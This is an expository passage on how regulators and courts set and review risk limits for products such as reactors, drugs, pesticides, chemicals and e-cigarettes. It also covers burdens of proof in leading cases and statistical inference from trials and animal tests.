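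Congress limited the risk a nuclear reactor may pose but did not put a number on that limit. The Atomic Energy Act requires that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, be able to find that a plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC looks for "reasonable assurance" of that protection and decides through its own rules what is adequate. In a 1986 policy statement, it adopted two goals that are not legal limits. The first is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, and the second is a similar goal for cancer.

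In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), it limits the dose near the plant to 25 rem over two hours in the accidents that designers must plan for. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a nuclear worker's normal limit is 5 rem a year.) For other accidents, applicants propose their own overall measures of risk and targets for them, according to *Navigating Nuclear* by the lawyer Campbell (2026). Calculations of accident probability, which are mostly supplementary under the older rules, become central. This approach gives unusual designs more flexibility, but it also means that applicants help define the risk limits they must meet.

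### Balancing benefit and harm

A ceiling of one in a million would keep many cancer drugs off the market, because some cause other cancers far more often than that. The drug statute allows the FDA to refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe for use under such conditions", meaning the conditions on its label. The FDA treats a drug as safe enough if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients its label covers, though a literal reading of the statute might exclude every drug with a serious side effect. Since 2012 the statute has required a structured assessment of benefits and risks. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for the painful complication of leprosy that Sheskin had treated, under strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

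The law on medical devices explicitly requires the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" from a device against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The maker of a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, must provide "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker need only show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

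The benefits that count vary from law to law. In drug law they are mostly benefits to patients. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which controls the sale of pesticides, a pesticide must not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that covers harm to people. The EPA decides what is unreasonable by considering "economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits", so a farmer's larger harvest counts in the pesticide's favor. A pesticide used on food must also stay within the separate limit on residues, and a larger harvest generally does not justify exceeding it.

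The FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to consider the whole population, both users and nonusers, including whether the product makes existing users more likely to quit and other people more likely to start. Suppose an e-cigarette does a tenth of the harm of smoking. Switching completely would spare a smoker nine-tenths of the harm, which would offset the harm to nine new users who would otherwise have used nothing. If there were more than nine such new users for each smoker who switched, the product would make public health worse.

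The FDA refused to authorize Juul's e-cigarettes in 2022, mainly because of gaps and conflicts in the company's toxicology data. It later withdrew that decision and authorized them in July 2025 under the same statutory test. Cigarettes already on the market on 15 February 2007 never had to pass this test, so a new product can fail it even if it is less harmful than older cigarettes still on sale.

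The hypothetical preservative passes a balancing test. Its annual benefit is $30 million and the two cancers count as a loss of $20 million, leaving a gain of $10 million. The wrapper raises the gain to $19 million, so a regulator who could attach conditions would require the wrapper. If the saved bread were worth only $15 million, the regulator would approve the preservative only with the wrapper.

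These results depend heavily on the value placed on preventing a cancer. If that value were $20 million instead of $10 million, the original preservative would cause a net loss of $10 million a year. Balancing also adds together gains and losses that may fall on different people. For example, bakers might keep most of the $30 million while their customers get the cancers.

### Reduction as far as reasonably practicable

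British safety law concentrates on precautions. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, anyone who supplies equipment or substances for use at work must ensure that they are safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty becomes a form of entry control in industries such as nuclear power, where an operator needs a license and regulators apply the same duty when deciding what to allow. Most suppliers covered by the duty can enter the market without permission.

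Under a test that British courts adopted in 1949, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test favors safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, but there is no agreed figure for how much more. The Health and Safety Executive, the main British safety regulator, also uses rough outer limits. It normally treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable whatever the benefit, and an annual risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable.

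If this duty applied to the preservative, the maker could sell it only with the wrapper, which prevents $10 million of harm a year for $1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to $10 million on the wrapper. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the maker would have to spend up to $30 million. It would not have to buy a $100 million machine to prevent the one remaining cancer. A lifetime risk of two in a million is only about one in 35 million a year, so an inspector might never raise the matter, but the duty to take a cheap precaution applies even to small risks.

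A reduction duty can therefore require the wrapper when a risk ceiling would not, because the duty still applies to risks below the ceiling. It can also let in a product that a balancing test would keep out. Once a useless preservative has its wrapper, the seller has no reasonable precaution left to take short of not selling it, so the duty would allow it. A balancing test would refuse it because it has no benefit to justify even one cancer a year.

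### The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA

American radiation law has long required operators to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The requirement to go below the limits is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations.

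The NRC's main complaint is that operators and inspectors often applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". Some plants spent far more on avoiding radiation than the agency estimated it was worth, and enforcement could be inconsistent. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon ALARA, explaining that it required only reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. The agency still accepts that description but now thinks practice has departed from it.

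The NRC proposed dropping ALARA without claiming that low doses are harmless, which would have been the simplest argument. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the agency kept the linear model as the best available basis for its standards and found too little evidence for a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. Such evidence is hard to get, largely because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, which would hide a small increase from low doses.

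If the linear model is right, the dose limits alone allow a lot of risk. Someone who received the full public limit of 0.1 rem every year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem. At a commonly used estimate of about 5% extra cancer risk per 100 rem, this would add between three and four in a thousand to their lifetime risk, well over a thousand times the risk from the preservative. People living near reactors receive much less than the limit, partly because ALARA has required operators to reduce releases further. The effect of dropping ALARA will therefore depend on its replacement, which the NRC calls a "graded approach" to managing doses below the limits.

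The NRC (2026) said in a press release that dose limits would not change, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency was "not lowering the standard for safety". The standard limits would stay in place, but the proposal would make them easier to exceed. It would let workers go over some annual limits if their doses stayed within a cap covering several years, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for a rule that covers every company the agency licenses, though it could not quantify all the effects.

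ALARA remains in the general radiation rules for now. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September, gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. The alternative licensing rules in Part 53 already omit the term, and Campbell took that omission as a possible sign that the general rules would drop it too.

The NRC has made or proposed several other changes under the same presidential order. A second NRC (2026) press release announced more flexible rules for nearly every stage of a reactor's life, from design to closure, and the timeline lists the final version for 26 February 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October 2026 the agency finalized a rule letting applicants reuse data from Energy and Defense Department reactor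 projects. Critics feared weaker review, but the NRC said applicants must meet the same requirements and it would still judge safety independently. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a November rule set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings.

None of this changes the statutory test of "adequate protection", but the danger is that the NRC will have less time and expertise to apply it. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop.

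### New chemicals and missing information

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new industrial chemical. Until 2016, it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. American drug law had the same default between 1938 and 1962.

In 2016 Congress amended the Act to require the EPA to make a finding about every new chemical before production begins. If the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can proceed. If it finds that the chemical presents such a risk, the EPA must restrict or ban the chemical. If the EPA has too little information for "a reasoned evaluation", it must issue an order that protects against unreasonable risk. The order can allow production within limits, such as a cap on volume or a ban on releases into water, or it can prohibit production until the company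 supplies test results.

If the EPA misses its legal deadline, the company no longer gets permission by default. The agency must generally refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a finding.

The 2016 law requires the EPA to decide whether a new chemical's risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", whereas FIFRA uses "unreasonable" for a balancing test. The 2016 law therefore sets a ceiling on risk but doesn't specify a number. The agency must also consider people who are especially exposed or vulnerable, such as workers, children and pregnant women, so a low average risk is not enough.

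Missing data count against the applicant in most of these regimes, but not always to the same extent. The table compares them.

| Regime | Trigger | Test | Does benefit count? | Result of missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. food and color additives | Use in food | Must not "induce cancer" in people or animals; must also be safe in general | No | No approval |
| EU pesticide ingredients | Approval or renewal | Must not have a listed hazard, such as a category 1B carcinogen | Only under a narrow exception | Usually no approval |
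| U.S. pesticide residues | Residue on food | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | Rarely, for existing limits | No legal residue, or a wider safety margin |
| U.S. airliners | New or changed design | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable" | No | No certificate |
| U.S. reactors | Building or operating a plant | "Adequate protection" | No | No license |
| U.S. drugs | Sale of a new drug | Safe and effective for the labeled use | Yes, mainly to patients | Refusal |
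| U.S. high-risk devices | Sale of a new device | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | Yes, to patients | Refusal |
| U.S. pesticides (FIFRA) | Sale | No "unreasonable adverse effects" | Yes, including economic benefit | Refusal, or temporary permission while tests continue |
| U.S. tobacco products | Sale of a product new since February 2007 | "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" | Yes, across users and nonusers | Refusal |
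| British work safety | Supply for work; a license in some industries | Safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Only against the cost of a precaution | Possible breach of duty; no license where one is needed |
| New U.S. industrial chemicals | Manufacture or import | No "unreasonable risk" | No | Limits or a ban until data arrive |

A single substance can come under several of these tests, depending on how its maker sells it. The Delaney Clause would apply to the invented preservative if it were added to bread, and evidence that it caused cancer in rats would be enough to bar it. If it were sprayed on wheat as a fungicide, it would have to pass FIFRA's balancing test and meet the ceiling for residues. If it were an ingredient in an industrial lubricant, the EPA would review it as a new chemical and might allow it on the condition that workers wear gloves.

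## Who has to prove what, and how courts check it

The tests in that table can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose two equally good feeding studies disagree about the cancer risk of the invented preservative, and experts put the chance that it is too dangerous to sell at exactly 50%. Neither side can then prove its case, so the regulator refuses the preservative if the maker has to show that it is safe, but the maker can sell it for use in bread if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

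If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the burden of proof matters only when there is no evidence or when the evidence is exactly balanced, which is rare. At a 40% chance of danger the preservative would be legal whoever bore the burden, and at 60% it would be illegal. The burden matters far more when the standard is high. If the standard is 95%, a maker bearing the burden has to show that the chance of danger is 5% or less, and a regulator bearing it has to show that the chance is at least 95%, so whoever bears the burden loses when the chance is between those figures.

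A legislature can set the burden and standard of proof together to reflect what each mistake would cost. The product in the earlier example would bring society $100 million if safe and cost it $300 million if unsafe. If the regulator could decide only once, approval would lose money on average whenever the chance of danger was above 25%. The legislature could therefore require the applicant to show at least a 75% chance of safety, or let the regulator refuse by showing a 25% chance of danger. Statutes almost never give such percentages, so judges have had to work out how much evidence is enough.

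### Risk without a proven injury

In the early 1970s most American gasoline contained lead. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979. Lead was known to be poisonous, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, so the EPA could not identify anyone whom gasoline alone had made ill. The additive's makers sued, and the EPA had to justify the restriction because the product was already on sale.

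The makers won at first, before a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required the EPA to show that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reversed that ruling five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority held that endangering people means putting them at risk, which can happen long before anyone can prove an injury. It also held that the more serious a harm is, the less likely it needs to be to justify regulation. The majority wrote that regulators, "unequipped with crystal balls", sometimes have to act on little or no evidence, but it reviewed the studies at length before deciding that the EPA had drawn a rational conclusion from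 them. Wilkey, a dissenting judge in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, would have struck the rules down.

Later events supported the EPA. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners put less lead in gasoline. In 1977 Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to cover dangers that the agency could reasonably anticipate.

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court gave less leeway to the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures near 10. It relied on a general policy that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as it thought companies could manage.

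The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Stevens wrote that the statute aimed at significant risks, not at every risk. He gave two examples, neither meant as a legal limit. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, nobody could call the risk significant. If regularly breathing gasoline fumes containing benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to reduce it. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the usual ceiling for pesticide residues, one in a million, falls between them. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working lifetime as a rough benchmark.

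Stevens's opinion put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk at the old limit was "at least more likely than not", and said the agency could not shift that burden by making industry prove a safe level. OSHA would lose if its evidence were as evenly balanced as the evidence on the preservative. But the agency had to show only that a significant risk probably existed, not that any particular worker would probably get leukemia. That brings the ruling closer to *Ethyl* than it first appears, since a one-in-a-thousand risk can be well established even though it is unlikely to harm any given worker. Stevens also let OSHA choose cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

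Only two justices joined the whole opinion. A fourth joined most of it, and the fifth vote came from Justice Rehnquist, who thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that workers would bear the risk of whatever science had not yet settled. In 1987 OSHA reissued its limit of 1 part per million, with an estimate that the risk at the old limit was far above one in a thousand. Requiring OSHA to quantify the risk gave the rule a better foundation, but it also left workers under the old limit for seven more years.

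### Predictions at the frontier of science

Neither ruling settles how closely judges should check a forecast that nobody can yet test. The Supreme Court faced that question in a case about nuclear waste. The NRC had told its licensing boards to treat permanent storage of certain wastes as having no significant environmental impact when they evaluated a new reactor. No permanent store existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged this assumption. The D.C. Circuit rejected it because the NRC had not allowed the boards to consider the uncertainty, as *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) explains.

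The Supreme Court reversed that decision, 8–0. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, O'Connor (1983) wrote that courts should generally defer most to an agency when it makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Court found it reasonable that the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty, deliberately overestimated some other releases, and concluded that the uncertainty was too small to change the decision on any single plant.

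Deference protected an optimistic forecast here, though people sometimes cite it as support for precaution. A court that defers to the regulator will uphold a lenient prediction as readily as a strict one. It also risks deferring on a question that isn't scientific. Geologists can estimate the chance that a salt bed will leak, but they have no special authority on how large a chance the public should accept. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent store for its reactor waste, so nobody has been able to test the NRC's forecast.

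### Uncertain risks and hypothetical ones

European judges have tried to say how weak the evidence can be before a precaution becomes arbitrary. Farmers used to feed animals small doses of antibiotics to speed their growth, which raised fears that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, withdrew permission to use four of these antibiotics in feed. One was virginiamycin, made only by Pfizer Animal Health. Times Higher Education notes that several scientific bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the practice, but nobody had proved that it caused resistance in humans.

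Pfizer sued and lost in 2002. The court, now the EU General Court, held that regulators can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the court as ruling out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The Council had more than conjecture, because there was experimental evidence that antibiotic resistance could pass between bacteria. Its own scientific committee had found no immediate danger, but the court allowed the Council to reject that advice because the Council had given reasons and had other scientific evidence to rely on.

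The line between an uncertain risk and a hypothetical one is blurry. The risk from the preservative with two conflicting studies is clearly uncertain, since one of them found tumors. If both studies had found no harm and an official only pointed out that new chemicals sometimes cause cancer, the risk would be hypothetical. Many real disputes fall in between, such as when a chemical resembles a known carcinogen but nobody has tested it.

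In Pfizer's case, the Council was taking away an existing permission. EU pesticide law requires the maker to show that its product is safe to get permission in the first place, and the maker supplies the studies. Activists on trial in France for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that this law was not precautionary enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court upheld the law, in a ruling that *Fact or Fiction* analyzes. The court reasoned that because the maker bears the burden of proof, it naturally supplies the studies, provided that officials check them against independent research.

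### The FDA's refusal of flavored e-cigarettes

In the most important recent American case, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the applicants bore the burden of proof and said the regulator had misled them about how to meet it. In 2016 the FDA brought e-cigarettes under the tobacco statute, which made most of those already in shops illegal unless the agency authorized them. It delayed enforcement while makers applied, and a federal court set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for applications. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products, according to the Court's opinion. Two of them, Vapetasia and Wages and White Lion (trading as Triton Distribution), made liquids for refillable devices in flavors such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". The FDA refused both about a year after they applied, although the statute gave it 180 days.

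Published research had already convinced the FDA that sweet flavors attract young people, whatever device they use, so it did not ask each company to study how many teenagers would take up its particular liquid. It counted that risk against every dessert, candy and fruit flavor, then asked whether the product's benefit outweighed it. The maker had to show that its sweet liquid helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored liquid, which appeals less to the young. If both helped smokers equally, the sweet one would add a risk to teenagers with no extra benefit.

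The FDA would accept a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign smokers to different flavors by chance and compare the results. It would also accept a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time, or other evidence that was reliable and robust enough. The companies submitted a review of published research, which concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether flavors help people stop smoking. Vapetasia added a survey in which about 83% of respondents said that e-cigarettes had helped them quit. The FDA objected that the survey was not tied to Vapetasia's own products. A more basic weakness was that users of tobacco-flavored liquids might have given the same answer.

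The companies complained more about what the FDA had told them beforehand than about the science. In 2018 the agency had said that no specific studies were required, and in 2019 that it would not expect long-term ones. In an internal memorandum of July 2021, it called the lack of a trial or cohort study a "fatal flaw". A memorandum in August again allowed for other evidence, but the agency withdrew it eight days later, just before refusing the two companies. They also complained that the FDA had let them choose which products to compare with their own, and had said it was most concerned about cartridge devices, which they did not make.

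Triton and Vapetasia's best argument was that the FDA had not evaluated their marketing plans, which set out how each company would keep its products away from children. The agency had described such plans as "critical" to its review, and the two companies had promised age checks and limits on quantities. The FDA said it skipped the plans "for the sake of efficiency" because no plan it had seen had reduced the appeal to young people enough. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies and called the FDA's conduct a surprise switch.

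In April 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. An American agency can change its policy if it admits the change, gives good reasons for it and considers those who relied on the old policy. The Court first asked whether the FDA had changed its policy, and found that it had not done so on the evidence, the comparisons or the devices. In its 2019 guidance, the FDA had warned that literature reviews were weak evidence and that studies had to be relevant to the maker's own product. It had not explicitly said that companies must compare sweet flavors with tobacco flavors, but the Court thought this followed naturally from the agency's stated worries about flavors. The companies had also tried to make such comparisons in their applications. The FDA said it had not relied on the "fatal flaw" memorandum, and the Court accepted this because the companies had no strong evidence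 of bad faith.

The Court did not decide what should follow from the FDA's failure to read the marketing plans. Before the Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that it made no difference because the agency had refused other companies with essentially the same plans. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court called that test too strict, suggested that the FDA's might be too loose, and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that one line of precedent requires courts to return a flawed decision to the agency, while another requires them to overlook harmless errors.

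The Court also did not say whether the FDA should have issued a formal rule before refusing applications on this scale, or whether the companies had a constitutional right to clearer notice. It only assumed that an agency has to explain a departure from guidance that does not bind it. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) lists that point as unresolved too.

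Washington Legal Foundation's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), by a group that filed a brief against the FDA, describes the agency as telling companies that they need not include certain information and then refusing them for omitting it. That overstates what the FDA said, since it always reserved the right to find the evidence inadequate. But the complaint has some force, because the Court itself described an agency "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide. The FDA acted lawfully on three of the four points, but that doesn't mean it ran a good process. A company that had known in 2019 that it needed a comparative trial could have run one or avoided the cost of applying.

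The FDA's refusals may have protected many children. Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025) reports that 5 million young people said they vaped in 2019 and 1.63 million in 2024. It is hard to know how much of that fall the FDA caused, because Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019 and the pandemic closed schools soon afterward. As of January 2025, the agency had authorized 34 e-cigarettes, all tobacco or menthol flavored, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*.

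### Questions of law after Loper Bright

About nine months before the e-cigarette ruling, the Supreme Court ended one kind of deference to agencies. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

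Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy. When they review decisions on individual cases, they accept an agency's findings unless these are "unsupported by substantial evidence" (*After Chevron*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). In court, substantial evidence means roughly the evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. This is a lower standard than in the 1962 drug amendments, where the same phrase requires well-controlled investigations.

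Suppose the EPA bans a new solvent as an unreasonable risk. The company argues that the statute does not cover risks to workers who ignore safety instructions, and that the solvent would not harm them anyway. A judge would now interpret the statute without deferring to the EPA, but would review the agency's prediction of harm only for whether it was reasonable and supported by evidence. If *Ethyl* arose today, the court would have to decide independently whether "endanger" includes an unproven risk, but could still defer to the EPA's reading of the blood studies.

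The division is less clear when a statute uses a word like "appropriate", which Congress often does to give agencies discretion. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) notes that once courts have settled the limits of that discretion, they still defer to how the agency uses it. A law firm's note, Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, reads the e-cigarette ruling as a reminder of how much courts still defer to agencies. The ruling is only partial evidence of this, because the companies mainly argued that the FDA had changed its position, not that it had misread the statute.

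### What a regulator owes an applicant

In all these cases the judges left the forecast largely to the regulator and concentrated on how the regulator had reached it. American courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained how the data connect to its decision. The Council had to give a similar explanation when it rejected its own experts' advice on virginiamycin. A regulator that declares a product too risky without explaining why will usually lose, even if it is right about the risk.

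The explanation has to come from the record, meaning the evidence and reasons the agency had when it decided. When the FDA's lawyers told the Fifth Circuit that officials had at least read summaries of the marketing plans, the judges dismissed this as a justification invented afterward. The rule protects applicants from having to answer new reasons in court, and it gives officials a strong reason to write down their doubts, as the NRC did over nuclear waste.

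Applicants can expect less help in working out what evidence to submit. Triton and Vapetasia did not claim that the tobacco statute required the FDA to issue detailed guidance, and the Court said that agencies can generally develop their standards by deciding individual applications. The FDA did not issue its formal rule on what an application must contain until October 2021, after the refusals. In the United States, the duty of notice is therefore mostly a duty not to mislead, which overlaps with the duty to be consistent. This gives agencies a reason to stay vague, because it is harder to show that an agency has been inconsistent if it never said anything specific.

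Applicants can appeal, but an appeal seldom puts a product on the market. A company refused under the tobacco statute has 30 days to go to court, and if it wins, the court normally sends the application back for a new decision. Whether the refusal or ban applies while the case is pending can matter as much as the result. The Fifth Circuit at first suspended the refusal of Triton's products. The Court of First Instance (1999) would not suspend the ban in Pfizer's case, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health, and Pfizer lost the case more than three years later.

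### Proof of a negative

The standard objection to putting the burden of proof on the applicant is that nobody can prove a negative. However many tests a company runs, harm might still appear in people it did not study or after the tests end. A regulator that wanted to block a product could always ask for another study. OSHA's policy on carcinogens came close to demanding the impossible, since it required industry to prove that a safe level of exposure existed, while OSHA assumed that none did.

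The usual reply is that applicants have to support a limited claim, not prove that harm is impossible. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, its maker can say with 95% confidence that the reaction affects fewer than about one in a thousand. The judges in Pfizer's case accepted that zero risk does not exist and said regulators cannot demand it. Some applicants also have to prove a positive claim. Triton had to show that its liquids helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did, which a trial could have confirmed.

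This reply works less well for rare harms. To support a limit of one in a million in the same way, the maker would have to test the product on about three million people, which it cannot do before it has permission to sell. The burden then amounts to a ban unless the regulator accepts indirect evidence, such as animal tests or experience with similar products. The reply also depends on the applicant knowing which harms to look for. A company can test for liver damage, birth defects and cancer if the regulator names them and says how large a study it wants. If the regulator asks only for proof that nothing will go wrong, no study can be large enough, and the objection is correct.

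## Predicting harm from tests, calculations and comparisons

An applicant who only has to support a limited claim, such as a reaction rate below one in a thousand, still needs evidence for that figure. Makers and regulators cannot observe a product's future users, so they study a few thousand patients, or rats, or an older chemical, or the parts of a machine, and infer from the results how the product will affect those users.

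### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers give some people the product and others a placebo or an existing treatment, usually choosing at random, and compare what happens. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the product. The prediction is that buyers will respond as the people in the trial did. It can be wrong if buyers are older or sicker than those people, are pregnant, or use the product for longer. Merrell's one study of thalidomide in pregnancy covered only the last months, long after a baby's limbs have formed.

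Trials also often measure a stand-in, called a surrogate outcome, because the result that matters takes too long to appear. In the 1980s, for example, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs on the assumption that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. In about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they also disturbed the heart in a way that counting those beats did not reveal. Some surrogates are much more reliable. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, which researchers know because they counted strokes in large trials.

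Rare injuries are a problem even when a trial measures the right thing. Suppose a drug injures a fraction *p* of patients and a trial includes *n* of them. The chance that the trial sees no injuries is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest injury rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

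The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The statistician James Hanley popularized the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it is valid with more than 30 patients.

If a trial of 3,000 patients records no injuries, the true injury rate could still be one in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 of them could be injured. If the true rate were one in 3,000, a trial of that size would record no injuries 37% of the time.

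The rule works only if doctors would attribute a single case to the drug. Limb defects like those from thalidomide were otherwise so rare that a few cases stood out. Heart attacks are common, so researchers have to compare rates. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack without the drug and 1.1% would with it, the added risk is again one in 1,000, but a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

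People also misuse the rule by treating its upper limit as an estimate. Suppose a medical pump can fail in ten ways and none has happened in 3,000 uses. Applying the rule to each way and adding the results gives a possible failure rate of one in 100. Applying it once to the whole pump, which never failed, gives one in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding, and of muddled comparisons when decision makers use the rule for one treatment and a different method for another. A new operation with no deaths in 300 patients has an upper limit of 1%, which looks worse than an old one with one death in 500, or 0.2%, though the new one may well be safer.

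*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the trial results with other evidence instead of relying on a deliberately cautious limit. If similar drugs cause liver failure in one patient in 2,000, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases is weak reassurance, because an equally dangerous drug would produce that result 22% of the time. This approach is difficult for a regulator to apply when the applicant and its critics disagree about which drugs are similar.

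### Animal tests

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose that does no detectable harm. They usually divide it by 100, applying the same two factors of ten that the EPA uses for pesticide residues. A dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in animals becomes 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day for people. Two FDA scientists proposed dividing by 100 in 1954.

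The factor of ten between animals and people has some basis in physiology. Small animals clear most chemicals from their bodies faster than large ones. A common formula scales the total dose with body weight raised to the power of three-quarters. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, so the formula gives the person about a quarter of the rat's dose per kilogram. World Health Organization guidance accordingly splits the ten into a factor of 4 for how the body handles a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly tissues react to it. The guidance divides the factor of ten for human variation equally between the same two parts, because people also differ in both. Researchers with good data on a particular chemical can replace any of these parts with a measured value.

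Dividing the harmless dose by 100 doesn't correct for a poor experiment. If a dose harms none of 50 rats, it could still harm as many as 6% of rats, by the rule of three. A smaller study misses more harm, so it tends to report a higher harmless dose, which gives the maker a more generous limit. Regulators increasingly avoid this by fitting a curve to the results at all doses and taking a cautious estimate of the dose that harms, say, 10% of the animals. A smaller study then has a wider margin of error, which lowers the limit.

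A factor of ten does not always cover the difference between species. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six suffered organ failure within a day but survived. The antibody switched on immune cells, including some human cells whose counterparts in monkeys lacked its target. Thalidomide deforms the limbs of unborn rabbits and monkeys but generally not those of rats and mice, so a company could have tested it in pregnant rats and found no such defects. A substance can also cause harm in animals that it would not cause in people, as is probably true of the tumors that Red No. 3 caused in male rats.

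Cancer tests also require extrapolating from high doses to low ones. A laboratory that tests 50 rats per dose has to use doses large enough to cause tumors in several of them. If 100 milligrams causes extra tumors in 10% of rats, a straight line down to zero predicts one extra tumor per million rats at a thousandth of a milligram. Checking that prediction directly would take millions of rats. In the 1970s, American government researchers fed a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice, which was only enough to measure tumor rates near 1%. Liver tumors rose roughly in proportion to the dose, but bladder tumors stayed rare at low doses and then rose steeply. A straight line would have been about right for the liver but would have overstated the risk to the bladder at low doses.

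### Comparison with similar products

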